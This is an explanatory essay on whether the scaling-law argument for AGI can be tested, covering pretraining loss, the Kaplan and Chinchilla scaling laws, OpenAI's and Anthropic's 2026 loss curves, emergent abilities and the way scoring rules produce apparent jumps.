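# Can the scaling-law argument for AGI be tested, and can forecasts of its arrival be calibrated?

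## The argument from scaling to AGI, and what would count as a test

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most or all cognitive work at least as well as people. Forecasts of its arrival span most of a century. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for RAND, reports that some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years. It also reports a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median answer was 2047 under one wording of the question and 2116 under another. Many of the early forecasts rest on the argument that AI systems have improved predictably as developers scaled them up, that developers will keep scaling them up, and that AGI will therefore follow.

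### How a language model learns

The systems in question are mostly large language models, programs that continue a text. A model starts as a huge set of random numbers, called parameters. Developers split a large body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and have the model assign a probability to every possible next token. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, give the example of "the cat jumped on the", where the opening words narrow down what can follow. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually came next more likely. Nobody has to label the answers in this first stage, called pretraining, because the text already contains them.

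Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability. A probability of 1 gives 0, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6. The loss for a whole text, also known as log-perplexity, is the average over all its tokens. Developers measure it on text held out from training, so that the model can't lower its loss by memorising.

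In November 2026 OpenAI published such figures for its own models. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a later model about 0.76. These losses mean that the models typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively. Losses are comparable only when they are measured on the same text, split into tokens in the same way.

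Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and it rises with the number of parameters and the amount of text. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for handling severe risks from AGI, cites earlier work that found compute for the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2024. Some training compute goes into reinforcement learning, a second stage after pretraining in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure rewards good results. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, pretraining once took 90 to 99% of the total, but developers now also rely heavily on later methods. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that loss measures the raw pretrained model and does not depend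 on the second stage.

Researchers measure a finished model's abilities separately, usually with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Sarma and colleagues report that scores on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, rose from about 44% for GPT-3 in 2020 to over 86% for several models by 2024. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, meaning that the best models all score near the top and the test no longer distinguishes between them.

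### Four premises

Spelled out, the scaling-law argument needs four things to be true.

1. Loss falls predictably as developers add compute, data and parameters.
2. Lower loss brings new abilities.
3. The improvement will continue for long enough.
4. Enough improvement of this kind amounts to AGI.

Writers divide the argument in similar ways. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call the first premise the weak scaling hypothesis, and their strong scaling hypothesis is close to the second premise. Sarma and colleagues, who focus on the later steps, separate "continuation" (whether scaling will keep delivering gains) from "sufficiency" (whether those gains are the right ones for general intelligence). Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist and a proponent of the argument, holds in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple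 process, training a predictor on a very large body of text.

The conclusion follows only if every premise holds. If the first is false, making a model bigger raises its cost without improving it. The second could be false even if the first is true, because the abilities that matter might depend on a final reduction in loss too small to measure. Loss could then fall as predicted for years without those abilities appearing. Money, chips, electricity or text could also run out too early, which would stall progress. Even if none of this happens, models might become superb at exams and programming and still lack something that general intelligence requires. Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks so. As Sarma and colleagues summarise his position, models that only predict the next token have no model of the world, no grounding in the senses and no capacity to plan.

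The argument succeeds only if every premise is true, so the probabilities of the premises multiply. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole argument 41%. Their probability of AGI can be higher, because AGI could also arrive by another route, such as a new way of training.

The smooth loss curves are evidence only for the first premise. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that picking the model with lower perplexity does not always pick the more accurate one. For example, suppose two models answer ten questions with two options each. One assigns 51% probability to the right option every time, so it gets all ten right, with an average loss of 0.67. The other assigns 99% to the right option on nine questions and 40% on the tenth, so it gets one wrong, yet its average loss is only 0.10 because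 it is more confident on the other nine. This does not show that lower loss usually fails to bring greater ability in practice, but it does mean that the link between them needs its own evidence.

Rising ability does not prove the link between falling loss and ability either. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's figures as showing little change in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. (OpenAI changed its tokens between the two models, and he notes a worry that the figures do not correct for that.) If he is right, the benchmark gains of those years are poor evidence that falling loss brings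 abilities, since loss was hardly falling. Defenders of the scaling argument can, and probably should, extend it to include training after pretraining, but the scaling laws for pretraining loss do not support that extension.

Shah and colleagues consider it strongly supported that compute, data and better methods drove past gains. They are less confident that more of the same will keep producing meaningful gains, a claim for which they see "reasonable support", with some uncertainty. Even if that claim is true, it doesn't establish that the gains will add up to AGI.

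### Scaling laws and time trends

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how loss falls as scale grows while the training method stays fixed. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes its simplest form as a power law, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The formula doesn't include time, so to get a date from it, a forecaster also has to forecast how much compute developers will use and when.

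A time trend tracks how loss, a benchmark score or some other measure changes from year to year, whatever the cause, and does not hold the method fixed. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* illustrates the difference between adding compute and improving methods with a graph of ability against training compute. More compute moves a model along the curve, while a better method, such as cleverer filtering of the training data, shifts the whole curve to the left, so that the same ability takes less compute. A time trend combines the two effects, and the second is large. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is a 2.8-fold gain a year from methods, alongside the fourfold growth in compute itself.

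By 2026, at least one company had shifted further from relying on compute toward improving its methods. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Shah and colleagues give a figure of about 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4. So some of the strongest models of 2026 used less than five times the compute of a model from early 2023, whereas fourfold annual growth would have increased compute 64 times in three years. A scaling law with the method held fixed therefore accounts for only a small part of the difference between those models and GPT-4.

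Time trends can also break without any scaling law breaking. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's losses in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the AI evaluator METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times faster. A drop the size of the one from GPT-4 to the model at 0.76 takes nearly seven years at the old pace and less than one at the new pace, so a forecast that extended the old line would have been badly wrong. The chart can't show whether OpenAI's models left their scaling curve or OpenAI used more compute or better methods, because its horizontal axis is the date. Raschka asks for the same plot with training compute on that axis.

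Measures of ability have the same problem. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's capabilities index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. The timing suggests that a change in method caused the speedup, but does not prove it. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, observe that compute and the length of tasks AI agents can complete have both grown exponentially since 2019. Because the two have risen together so steadily, a forecaster cannot tell from the trend alone what would happen to task length if compute growth slowed.

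### What makes something a test

A test has two parts: a prediction that somebody fixes before the result is in, and a possible result that would count against it.

The first premise meets this standard easily. A developer can fit a curve to small models, use it to predict the loss of a model a thousand times larger, and then train that model. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin say the premise would be refuted if loss stopped falling as compute rose. The prediction must specify the method and the data, or its defender can blame any miss on a botched training run.

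Many statements in this debate look like tests but have only one of the parts a test needs. According to overfeed.news's summary of his post, Pachocki tells readers to expect further "transformative capabilities" once loss enters a window of about 0.68 to 0.7. The window is precise and fixed in advance, but the capabilities are not named, so it is hard to see what a model with a loss of 0.69 would have to fail at for the forecast to be wrong. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin think the strong scaling hypothesis as a whole has this defect. The word "plausible" can also make a claim hard to test. Shah and colleagues argue that compute, data and efficiency can plausibly keep growing at their historical rates until about 2030, so a slowdown in 2028 would not contradict them. They do better when they list what would falsify their broader assumption that current methods will stay dominant: progress slows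 to an indefinite crawl, or a new approach displaces the current one. But "indefinite" does not specify how long the crawl must last before the assumption counts as false.

Some tests are also more informative than others. The prediction that next year's models will beat this year's is fixed and could fail, but hardly anyone expects it to, so its success would change few minds. A prediction that a named score will fall within a narrow range by a named date could more easily fail, so its success would be more informative. When nobody can wait for new results, a backtest is a useful substitute. The forecaster fits a method to old data only and checks it against later data. This is a weaker test than forecasting results that don't exist yet, because whoever picks the method already knows roughly how the later years went.

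For the fourth premise somebody would have to say in advance which achievements would be enough, and that depends on what AGI means.

### Which AGI?

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a system that performs most economically valuable work at human level or better. The 2023 survey of researchers asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which Sarma and colleagues describe as machines that outperform people at every task. An older survey used the same label for machines that can do most human professions as well as a typical person. The 2023 survey also asked about the full automation of labour, which covers every occupation. Shah and colleagues plan for a system that matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

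Suppose a forecaster predicts "AGI by the end of 2030". By that date, one system does nearly everything people do at a computer better than 99% of skilled adults, but no machine can rewire a house or bathe a patient.

| Definition | Where it comes from | Has the forecast come true? |
|---|---|---|
| 99th percentile of skilled adults, wide range of non-physical tasks | Shah and colleagues | Yes |
| Human level or better at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's charter | Disputed: it depends on whether manual work counts, and on how one measures "most" |
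| Better than people at every task | 2023 survey | No |
| Every occupation | 2023 survey | No |

Everyone agrees about the machine but still scores the forecast differently. If the developer had finished the system in 2029 and kept it in-house until 2031, they could also disagree about which date counts, since some forecasts concern when a capability first exists and others when it is used. Sarma and colleagues remark that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be correct.

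The wording of a question can change forecast dates even when the milestones should be close together. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. But the survey's median dates for these two milestones were 69 years apart. Forecasting platforms need criteria that an outsider can check, which narrows the target. Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes the platforms' dates earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions.

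## Whether loss falls as the curves predict

The first premise does not depend on how anyone defines AGI. It concerns a number that developers can measure, and researchers have a standard formula for predicting that number:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The other five quantities are constants. Researchers estimate them by training many models of different sizes on different amounts of text, then choosing the values that best match the measured losses.

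E is the loss that remains however good the predictor is, because a phrase like "my sister is called" doesn't determine which name comes next. A/N^α is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having too little text. The exponents α and β determine how quickly these two terms shrink as the model and the text grow.

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so a compute budget fixes the product of N and D, and the developer chooses how to split it. Because the loss formula adds separate terms for N and D, increasing one doesn't reduce the loss caused by a shortage of the other. With the constants DeepMind published in 2022, a developer with 1.4 trillion tokens can't get the loss below about 1.85, even with infinitely many parameters. The floor contributes 1.69 of that, and the shortage of text contributes 0.16.

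### What ten times the compute buys

A simpler law relates loss to compute alone. If loss is proportional to 1/C^0.05, where C is training compute, and has no floor, then ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Halving the loss would take 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times as much, because (2^20)^0.05 = 2. If compute grows fourfold a year, that would take ten years.

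Because the fitted curve has a floor, extra compute lowers the total loss by only a small percentage. DeepMind's 2022 constants predict a loss of about 1.93 for a budget of 6 × 10^23 operations, split optimally between model size and training data. Only 0.24 of that is above the floor. Ten times the compute would remove about 30% of the 0.24 and bring the loss to 1.86, a cut of less than 4% in the total. Halving the 0.24 would take about 90 times the compute, and no amount of compute would halve the total, because the floor of 1.69 is more than half of 1.93.

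The two laws soon give different predictions. If both start at 1.93, the law without a floor gives 1.53 after a hundredfold increase in compute, which is below the other law's floor. So a forecaster who extends a curve far beyond the data needs to know where the floor is, which is hard to estimate from models whose loss is still well above it. According to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), a German report on OpenAI's figures, Pachocki concedes that nobody knows how low the loss can go. He adds that small improvements close to the floor would correspond to large jumps.

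### How researchers fitted the laws, and revised them

The exponent of 0.05 comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), whose lead author, Jared Kaplan, is now at Anthropic. The team trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss followed power laws in parameters, data and compute, in some cases across more than seven orders of magnitude. Their fitted curves had no minimum loss, though they noted that the curves must flatten eventually. They also advised developers to use most of any extra compute to make models larger. With ten times the compute, the model should grow more than fivefold and the training text less than twofold.

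Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), at DeepMind, overturned that advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the source of the three-term formula. They trained more than 400 models and concluded that parameters and text should grow at about the same rate. They argued that the earlier error came partly from the learning-rate schedule, which makes adjustments smaller as training goes on. The 2020 team had not matched the schedule to the length of each run, so models trained on less text performed worse than they could have.

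DeepMind could check the new law against Gopher, a large model it already had, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. The formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for a model trained with similar compute but with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind trained that second model, called Chinchilla, and its loss was lower than Gopher's on every part of a large public collection of test text. Chinchilla was more than four times the size of any model used to fit the formula, so the result tested the formula beyond the range of its data.

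The constants were less certain than the curve's general shape. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed DeepMind's data from a published chart, fitted the formula again, and got a floor of 1.82 instead of 1.69. The difference of 0.13 is about half of the gap between Chinchilla's loss and the floor in the original fit.

GPT-4 provided a more demanding test. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of models trained the same way with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any partial results, the company used this curve to predict GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's internal codebase. The prediction could have been wrong, but the finished model's loss was very close to it. The main reason for caution is that companies can choose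 which predictions to publish, and if other developers made similar predictions that failed, they had little reason to say so.

### Bends that earlier data can't reveal

A ten-thousandfold extrapolation that succeeds is good evidence about that range of compute. It is weaker evidence about the next ten-thousandfold, because a curve can be straight for a long way and then bend. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022) worked out a formula for such curves in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*. For a curve with one bend, they multiply the ordinary power law by an extra factor:

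(1 + (C/d)^(1/f))^(−c·f)

Here d is the amount of compute at which the bend occurs, c is the change in the exponent, and f sets how gradual the bend is. When C is far below d, the factor is almost 1 and the curve looks like an ordinary power law. When C is far above d, the factor is approximately (C/d)^−c, so the curve has a new slope.

If the law has an exponent of 0.05 and a bend with c = −0.05, the two exponents cancel past the bend, and more compute brings no improvement. Suppose a developer's largest model so far has used a tenth of the compute at which the bend occurs. If the bend is gradual (f = 1), that model's loss is about 0.5% above the straight line, which the developer could easily mistake for noise. If the bend is sharp (f = 0.1), the gap is less than one part in a trillion. No measurement could detect a gap that small, so a better method of fitting the curve would not help.

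This argument doesn't make a bend likely. The sharp bends that Caballero and colleagues studied include scores on single tasks such as arithmetic, whereas loss is an average over many tokens, and averages tend to change smoothly. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) draws the same contrast between total loss, which follows smooth curves, and individual tasks, some of which plateau or get worse with scale. But loss can bend too. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed slight curvature at the top of their range, which would make the best model for a very large compute budget smaller than their straight line implied.

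Formulas that allow for bends don't fully solve the problem either. Hu and colleagues used one to predict task scores from loss, and gave it the true future loss rather than a forecast. Its errors were still about four times as large on unfamiliar model families as on new runs of familiar models. A curve fitted to models trained with one method therefore can't be relied on for models trained with another.

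### The loss figures of late 2026

After GPT-4, the leading companies published little that outsiders could use to check whether loss was still falling. But on 22 November 2026, Pachocki released the losses of 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's source code. He wanted developers to agree that none would let its models' loss fall below a given value until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a stated milestone.

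The loss falls unevenly. Mowshowitz sees a flat stretch between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except for GPT-4.5, which was a larger model. The loss starts to fall again with GPT-5.3, is much lower by GPT-6.2, and is lower still for an unreleased OpenAI model.

Cotra and Denain left the unreleased model out of METR's two-line fit, which shows the loss falling seven times faster since February 2026. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll, reports METR's range as roughly four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. The steep line also covers only about nine months. Over the whole period, from GPT-3.5 at 0.99 to the unreleased model at 0.76, the loss fell by an average of 0.05 to 0.06 a year.

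On 4 December Kaplan responded with Anthropic's own curve, which also falls over time. In an update to its analysis, METR judged that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly. According to Techkoll, part of METR's explanation is that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling, so the slope of Anthropic's curve changed less.

Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law work, also wrote that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods, has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. He added that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models, most of which stayed under 10^26 operations in 2026, had usually been too high.

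### What the figures test

OpenAI's chart contradicts the claim that pretraining had hit a wall. Raschka welcomed it as the first such evidence from a closed lab that pretraining is not plateauing. Loss was almost flat across the chart's 2024 and 2025 models, so people had reason to suspect a plateau then, but they were wrong to infer that no further improvement was available.

OpenAI's chart shows a trend over time, so neither the flat years nor the steep fall of 2026 confirms or refutes the scaling laws.

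Developers do not always aim for the lowest loss they can reach with their compute. Smaller models are cheaper to run, so developers often train a small model on far more text than Hoffmann and colleagues would recommend. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, put the excess at up to 100 times for leading models. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 formula, such a choice raises loss by about 0.07 for a budget of 6 × 10^23 operations, roughly as much as cutting the compute to a fifth would. A company that switched to small, cheap models for two years could therefore report no fall in loss over that period, even if every model's loss exactly matched the prediction of its scaling law.

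The steep part is just as hard to interpret without compute figures. How much more compute would OpenAI have needed to get from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 by scaling alone? The answer depends on constants that OpenAI has not published for this test text. Three illustrative choices give very different results:

| Assumed floor | Assumed exponent for compute | Extra compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 37 times |
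| 0.50 | 0.15 | 21 times |
| 0.65 | 0.15 | About 300 times |

Even if OpenAI revealed that the newer model had used 50 times GPT-4's compute, people could choose plausible constants to argue that the model had matched the law, beaten it or fallen short of it. To test the law, OpenAI would have to have fixed the constants beforehand, from smaller models built with the same method, as it did for GPT-4. A chart of 13 models that have already been trained cannot provide this test.

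Defenders also reply that better methods act like extra compute. If a new method needs only a third of the operations to reach the same loss, a run that uses it has three times the "effective compute", and loss may follow a simple law in effective compute even when it does not in raw operations. This may well be true, but the argument is circular if the fall in loss is the only evidence of how much the methods improved, because any fall would then fit the law. Testing the law therefore requires a separate measurement of the gain from better methods.

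### How much better methods contribute

For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han took a published recipe for building and training a model, and a public collection of training text. They then trained models on combinations of the two, such as an old recipe with new text, at several levels of compute up to 10^19 operations. At the highest level, better text had made training 12 times as efficient by 2025, and better recipes had made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent. If they multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient over the six years.

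That is far below the estimate Shah and colleagues cite, a halving every eight months, or about 500-fold over six years. The two estimates cover different years and measure different things, so they need not agree. Scale could also explain part of the gap, since GPT-4 used about two million times as much compute as the largest models in Patel and Han's experiment.

Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large models more than small ones. He illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the model. It might save about a tenth of the compute in a run of 10^20 operations, yet make a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. Such a method makes the scaling curve steeper as well as shifting it, so small experiments would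 understate the gain from better training methods. But they may overstate the gain from better text. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters most for small models, which have little room for low-quality text.

Their experiment also shows a problem with the idea of a fixed method. In their view, better recipes mattered mainly because they made large amounts of compute usable at all. As models grow, researchers have to solve one problem after another, such as unstable training and insufficient memory, so nobody could simply run the 2019 recipe at the scale of 2026. The phrase "while the training method stays fixed" describes experiments over a limited range well, but no developer has kept its method fixed over the whole history of large models. The long record of falling loss reflects both scaling and better methods, and the first premise is best supported when a forecaster claims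 only that loss falls as the two advance together.

### Why OpenAI's loss fell faster

In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum user gw (2026) thinks that OpenAI was mostly catching up. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years before a model code-named Spud arrived around March 2026, close to the corner in METR's chart. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Solving its pretraining problems would then have let OpenAI apply its stored-up improvements and unused computing capacity in quick succession. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but calls it the "null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving it out.

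Mowshowitz, by contrast, thinks the figures should make people more confident that progress is accelerating and will probably continue to. Anthropic's curve has a less clear corner, which fits gw's account somewhat better, since a company with no backlog would have no need to catch up suddenly. This evidence is weak, because Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026.

The two views lead to different expectations for 2027. Pachocki expects new abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.7. OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.76 to that range in about half a year at the pace since February 2026, but would take roughly three years at the pace of 2022 to 2025. If the recent fall came from a backlog, it should slow once OpenAI has used the backlog up. OpenAI can check this by measuring the loss of its next few models on the same text.

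METR expected a sudden improvement in loss to show up in broad indexes of ability, but neither Epoch's capabilities index nor METR's own index bends at the same point. In a METR research note of 5 December, described by Techkoll, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as long reasoning before an answer. Getting better at this raises benchmark scores but hardly changes the loss. OpenAI's models may have gained mainly from better use of output in some years and from lower loss in others, so that the indexes rose steadily. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a format that gets less review than its full reports.

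### Limits of the private test sets

The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the missing corner in OpenAI's chart could also be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it but does not rule it out, and notes that OpenAI admits its sample of held-out text is small. A small sample does less harm here than in an opinion poll, because every model is tested on the same text and an unusually hard passage raises the loss of them all. It could still mislead if it happened to favour the kinds of text that the newer models had trained on most.

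Ord's more specific worry is that loss on code could fall quickly while prediction of other text improves much less, because OpenAI tests its models on code and developers have been training newer models on more of it. Patel and Han scored their models on benchmarks because loss on any one test text depends partly on how closely the training text resembles it.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov calculated the losses of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models. He used web pages, code and a miscellaneous mix, all newer than the models' training data. The three sets of losses correlated strongly, which suggests that measuring loss on code rather than other text matters little. But the models ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and a very large model will usually beat a small one on any kind of text. The losses could therefore correlate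 strongly across that range even if one company's successive models improved more on code than on other text.

OpenAI changed its tokens with GPT-4o, which may also have distorted the trend. Suppose the old tokens divide a passage into 1,000 pieces and a model has an average loss of 0.9 on each, for a total of 900. If the new tokens divide the same passage into 900 pieces and a new model predicts the whole passage equally well, its average loss is 1.0, so it wrongly appears worse. Uncorrected, the switch would hide some progress between GPT-4 and its successors, making the flat years look flatter than they were and the later corner sharper. It would not explain the steep fall unless OpenAI changed its tokens again. Ivanov avoided the problem by adjusting his losses so that they did not depend on how a model splits text.

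Anthropic's curve can't resolve these doubts, because Anthropic measured its models on different text. The published curves don't even show which company's models predict text better. Limits on how low a model's loss may go would also give developers a motive to distort the numbers. As Ivanov observes, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite loss on ordinary text and could still be arbitrarily capable. A developer under a limit might use a subtler version of this trick, and outsiders who suspected it could not repeat the measurement without the private text.

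## Whether lower loss brings abilities that can be named in advance

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin consider the weak scaling hypothesis easy to test but uninteresting on its own. They point out that a broken scaling law would hardly matter if loss had no connection with what models can do. The argument for AGI therefore also depends on its second premise, that lower loss brings new abilities.

Lower loss could plausibly bring new abilities because a model has to find regularities to predict text it has never seen. For example, a model that has learned to add can predict the answer to a new sum with near certainty, so its loss on new arithmetic is lower than that of a model that has only memorised ten thousand sums. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call this idea the compression hypothesis. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, defended it in 2023 by saying that predicting the next token well means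 understanding the reality that produced it.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also cite an experiment with a language model that played the board game Othello. The model had built an internal representation of the board, and this representation affected the moves it chose. So a predictor can at least sometimes learn how the source of its data works. But the compression hypothesis doesn't predict which regularity a model will learn next, or at what loss.

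### Why the strong hypothesis is hard to refute

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's argument depends on the definition of "emergent ability". In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues defined one as an ability that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin find this too broad because it would include a child's speech and almost anything else people learn to do. They prefer two narrower criteria from Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo. The ability must go sharply from almost undetectable to nearly perfect, and it must be hard to predict when this will happen. The strong scaling hypothesis holds that abilities of this kind emerge as loss falls.

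Suppose a developer trains a model with a much lower loss and finds no new ability. A defender of the hypothesis can answer that the next ability needs an even lower loss, or that the testers looked for the wrong one. Both answers fit the hypothesis, because it includes the claim that nobody can predict which ability will appear or at what loss. If a new ability does appear, the defender can count it as a success without having named it in advance. The only claim left to test is that larger models may have new abilities, and no result could contradict that.

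Cognitive scientists also talk about emergence, but they start from known human abilities, such as using words or making decisions, and try to explain how simpler processes produce them. Such an explanation can fail because the ability it has to explain is fixed in advance.

I̶t seems fair to object that the conclusion follows partly from the definition.

The argument for AGI requires new abilities to appear, but not unpredictably. A defender could instead predict that models will gain a named ability once their loss falls below a named value. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin allow for this kind of revision, since they call the hypothesis unfalsifiable "in its current guise" and advise researchers to register their predictions before running an experiment.

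Rushing and Gomez-Lavin raise another objection that applies even when a forecaster names the ability. Tests designed for people may not measure what their names suggest when given to models. Journalists have credited GPT-4 with an IQ of 150 and Claude 3 with an IQ of 100. Psychologists think reasoning tests measure something general in people because people who score well on one tend to score well on others. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin say that the models' results lack the right correlations, so the IQ figures mean next to nothing. A prediction that a model will reach an IQ of 160 would be exact and easy to check, but we would learn little if it came true.

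### Sudden jumps and the scoring rule

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many sudden jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and a model has the same chance of getting each step right, independently of the others. Its chance of getting all 20 right is then the chance for one step raised to the 20th power.

| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of steps right | Chance of getting all 20 right |
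|---|---|---|
| 70% | 14 | 0.08% |
| 80% | 16 | 1.2% |
| 90% | 18 | 12% |
| 95% | 19 | 36% |
| 99% | 19.8 | 82% |

As a model's accuracy on each step of a 20-step task rises from 70% to 99%, its average score improves steadily from 14 to 19.8 if researchers give credit for each correct step. If they give credit only for a perfect answer, its success rate stays near zero until per-step accuracy reaches 80%, then rises from 12% to 82% as that accuracy goes from 90% to 99%. On 500 such tasks, a model with 70% accuracy per step would most likely score zero under the second method, and the ability would seem to be absent.

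Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in real models. GPT models seemed to acquire arithmetic suddenly when the researchers counted only fully correct answers, but improved smoothly when they instead counted how many symbols were wrong. The team also produced apparent jumps in image models by choosing a scoring rule that would create them.

The jump still matters to anyone who wants the task done, because a program with one wrong line in twenty may not run. But the scoring-rule reply makes the jump predictable. If the correct answer is a fixed string of 20 tokens, a model's chance of producing all of it is e^(−20L), where L is its average loss on those tokens. A fall in L from 0.105 to 0.010 gives the same rise from 12% to 82%. So a forecaster who can predict L for a larger model can predict the jump before any model has made it.

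In practice, a small error in the predicted accuracy per step would produce a much larger error in the forecast. If the forecaster predicts 97% accuracy per step and the model reaches 98%, the predicted success rate on a 20-step task is 54% and the true one is 67%. Errors also tend not to be independent, and a model that checks its work can recover from a wrong step. Changing the scoring rule doesn't smooth out every jump either. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites later work in which some abilities stayed "stubbornly emergent".

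### Predicting task scores from smaller models

OpenAI tried a forecast of this kind before it finished training GPT-4. According to its technical report, it used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. The company extrapolated the logarithm of the success rate, which changes more smoothly than the rate itself. Most of the predictions were close, although GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group of exercises. The report also describes a reasoning task on which models had been getting worse as they grew, until GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the earlier models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

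Lourie and colleagues wanted to know which of these outcomes is typical. They took the results of an earlier study, in which Gadre and colleagues had trained models on several collections of text and scored them on 46 common tasks. In a well-behaved case, the score follows the loss according to a formula such as

y = a·e^(cx) + b

where y is the score, x is the loss on held-out text, and a, b and c are constants that researchers fit separately for each task. If the formula holds, small models are enough to fit the constants, and the forecaster can then calculate the score of a larger model from its loss.

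Lourie and colleagues found that the scaling law relating loss to task score held closely for only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%. They sorted the other 28 into five kinds of irregular behaviour. On some tasks, models got worse as loss fell. On others, the score changed direction, was too noisy to extrapolate, or showed no trend. The last group is breakthroughs, where the score stays flat and then climbs steeply.

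These results are worse for forecasters than for the second premise. The formula fails to predict a breakthrough, but a breakthrough is still a case of lower loss bringing an ability. Only the tasks on which models got worse or didn't improve count against the premise, and some of those may have been too hard for the models in the study. For example, one of the tasks, BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, showed no visible trend in a second set of models, whose losses were all fairly similar, but a trend appeared in Gadre and colleagues' models, which covered a wider range of losses.

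The second set of models came from another project that used some of the same tasks and training text. Lourie and colleagues compared ten shared tasks and showed three where the two projects' trends differed. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, one project's results followed a clean scaling law, while the other's trend changed direction. The projects had formatted the questions differently, and one offered fewer answer choices. If details like these can change the shape of a curve, a forecaster has to specify them in advance along with the task.

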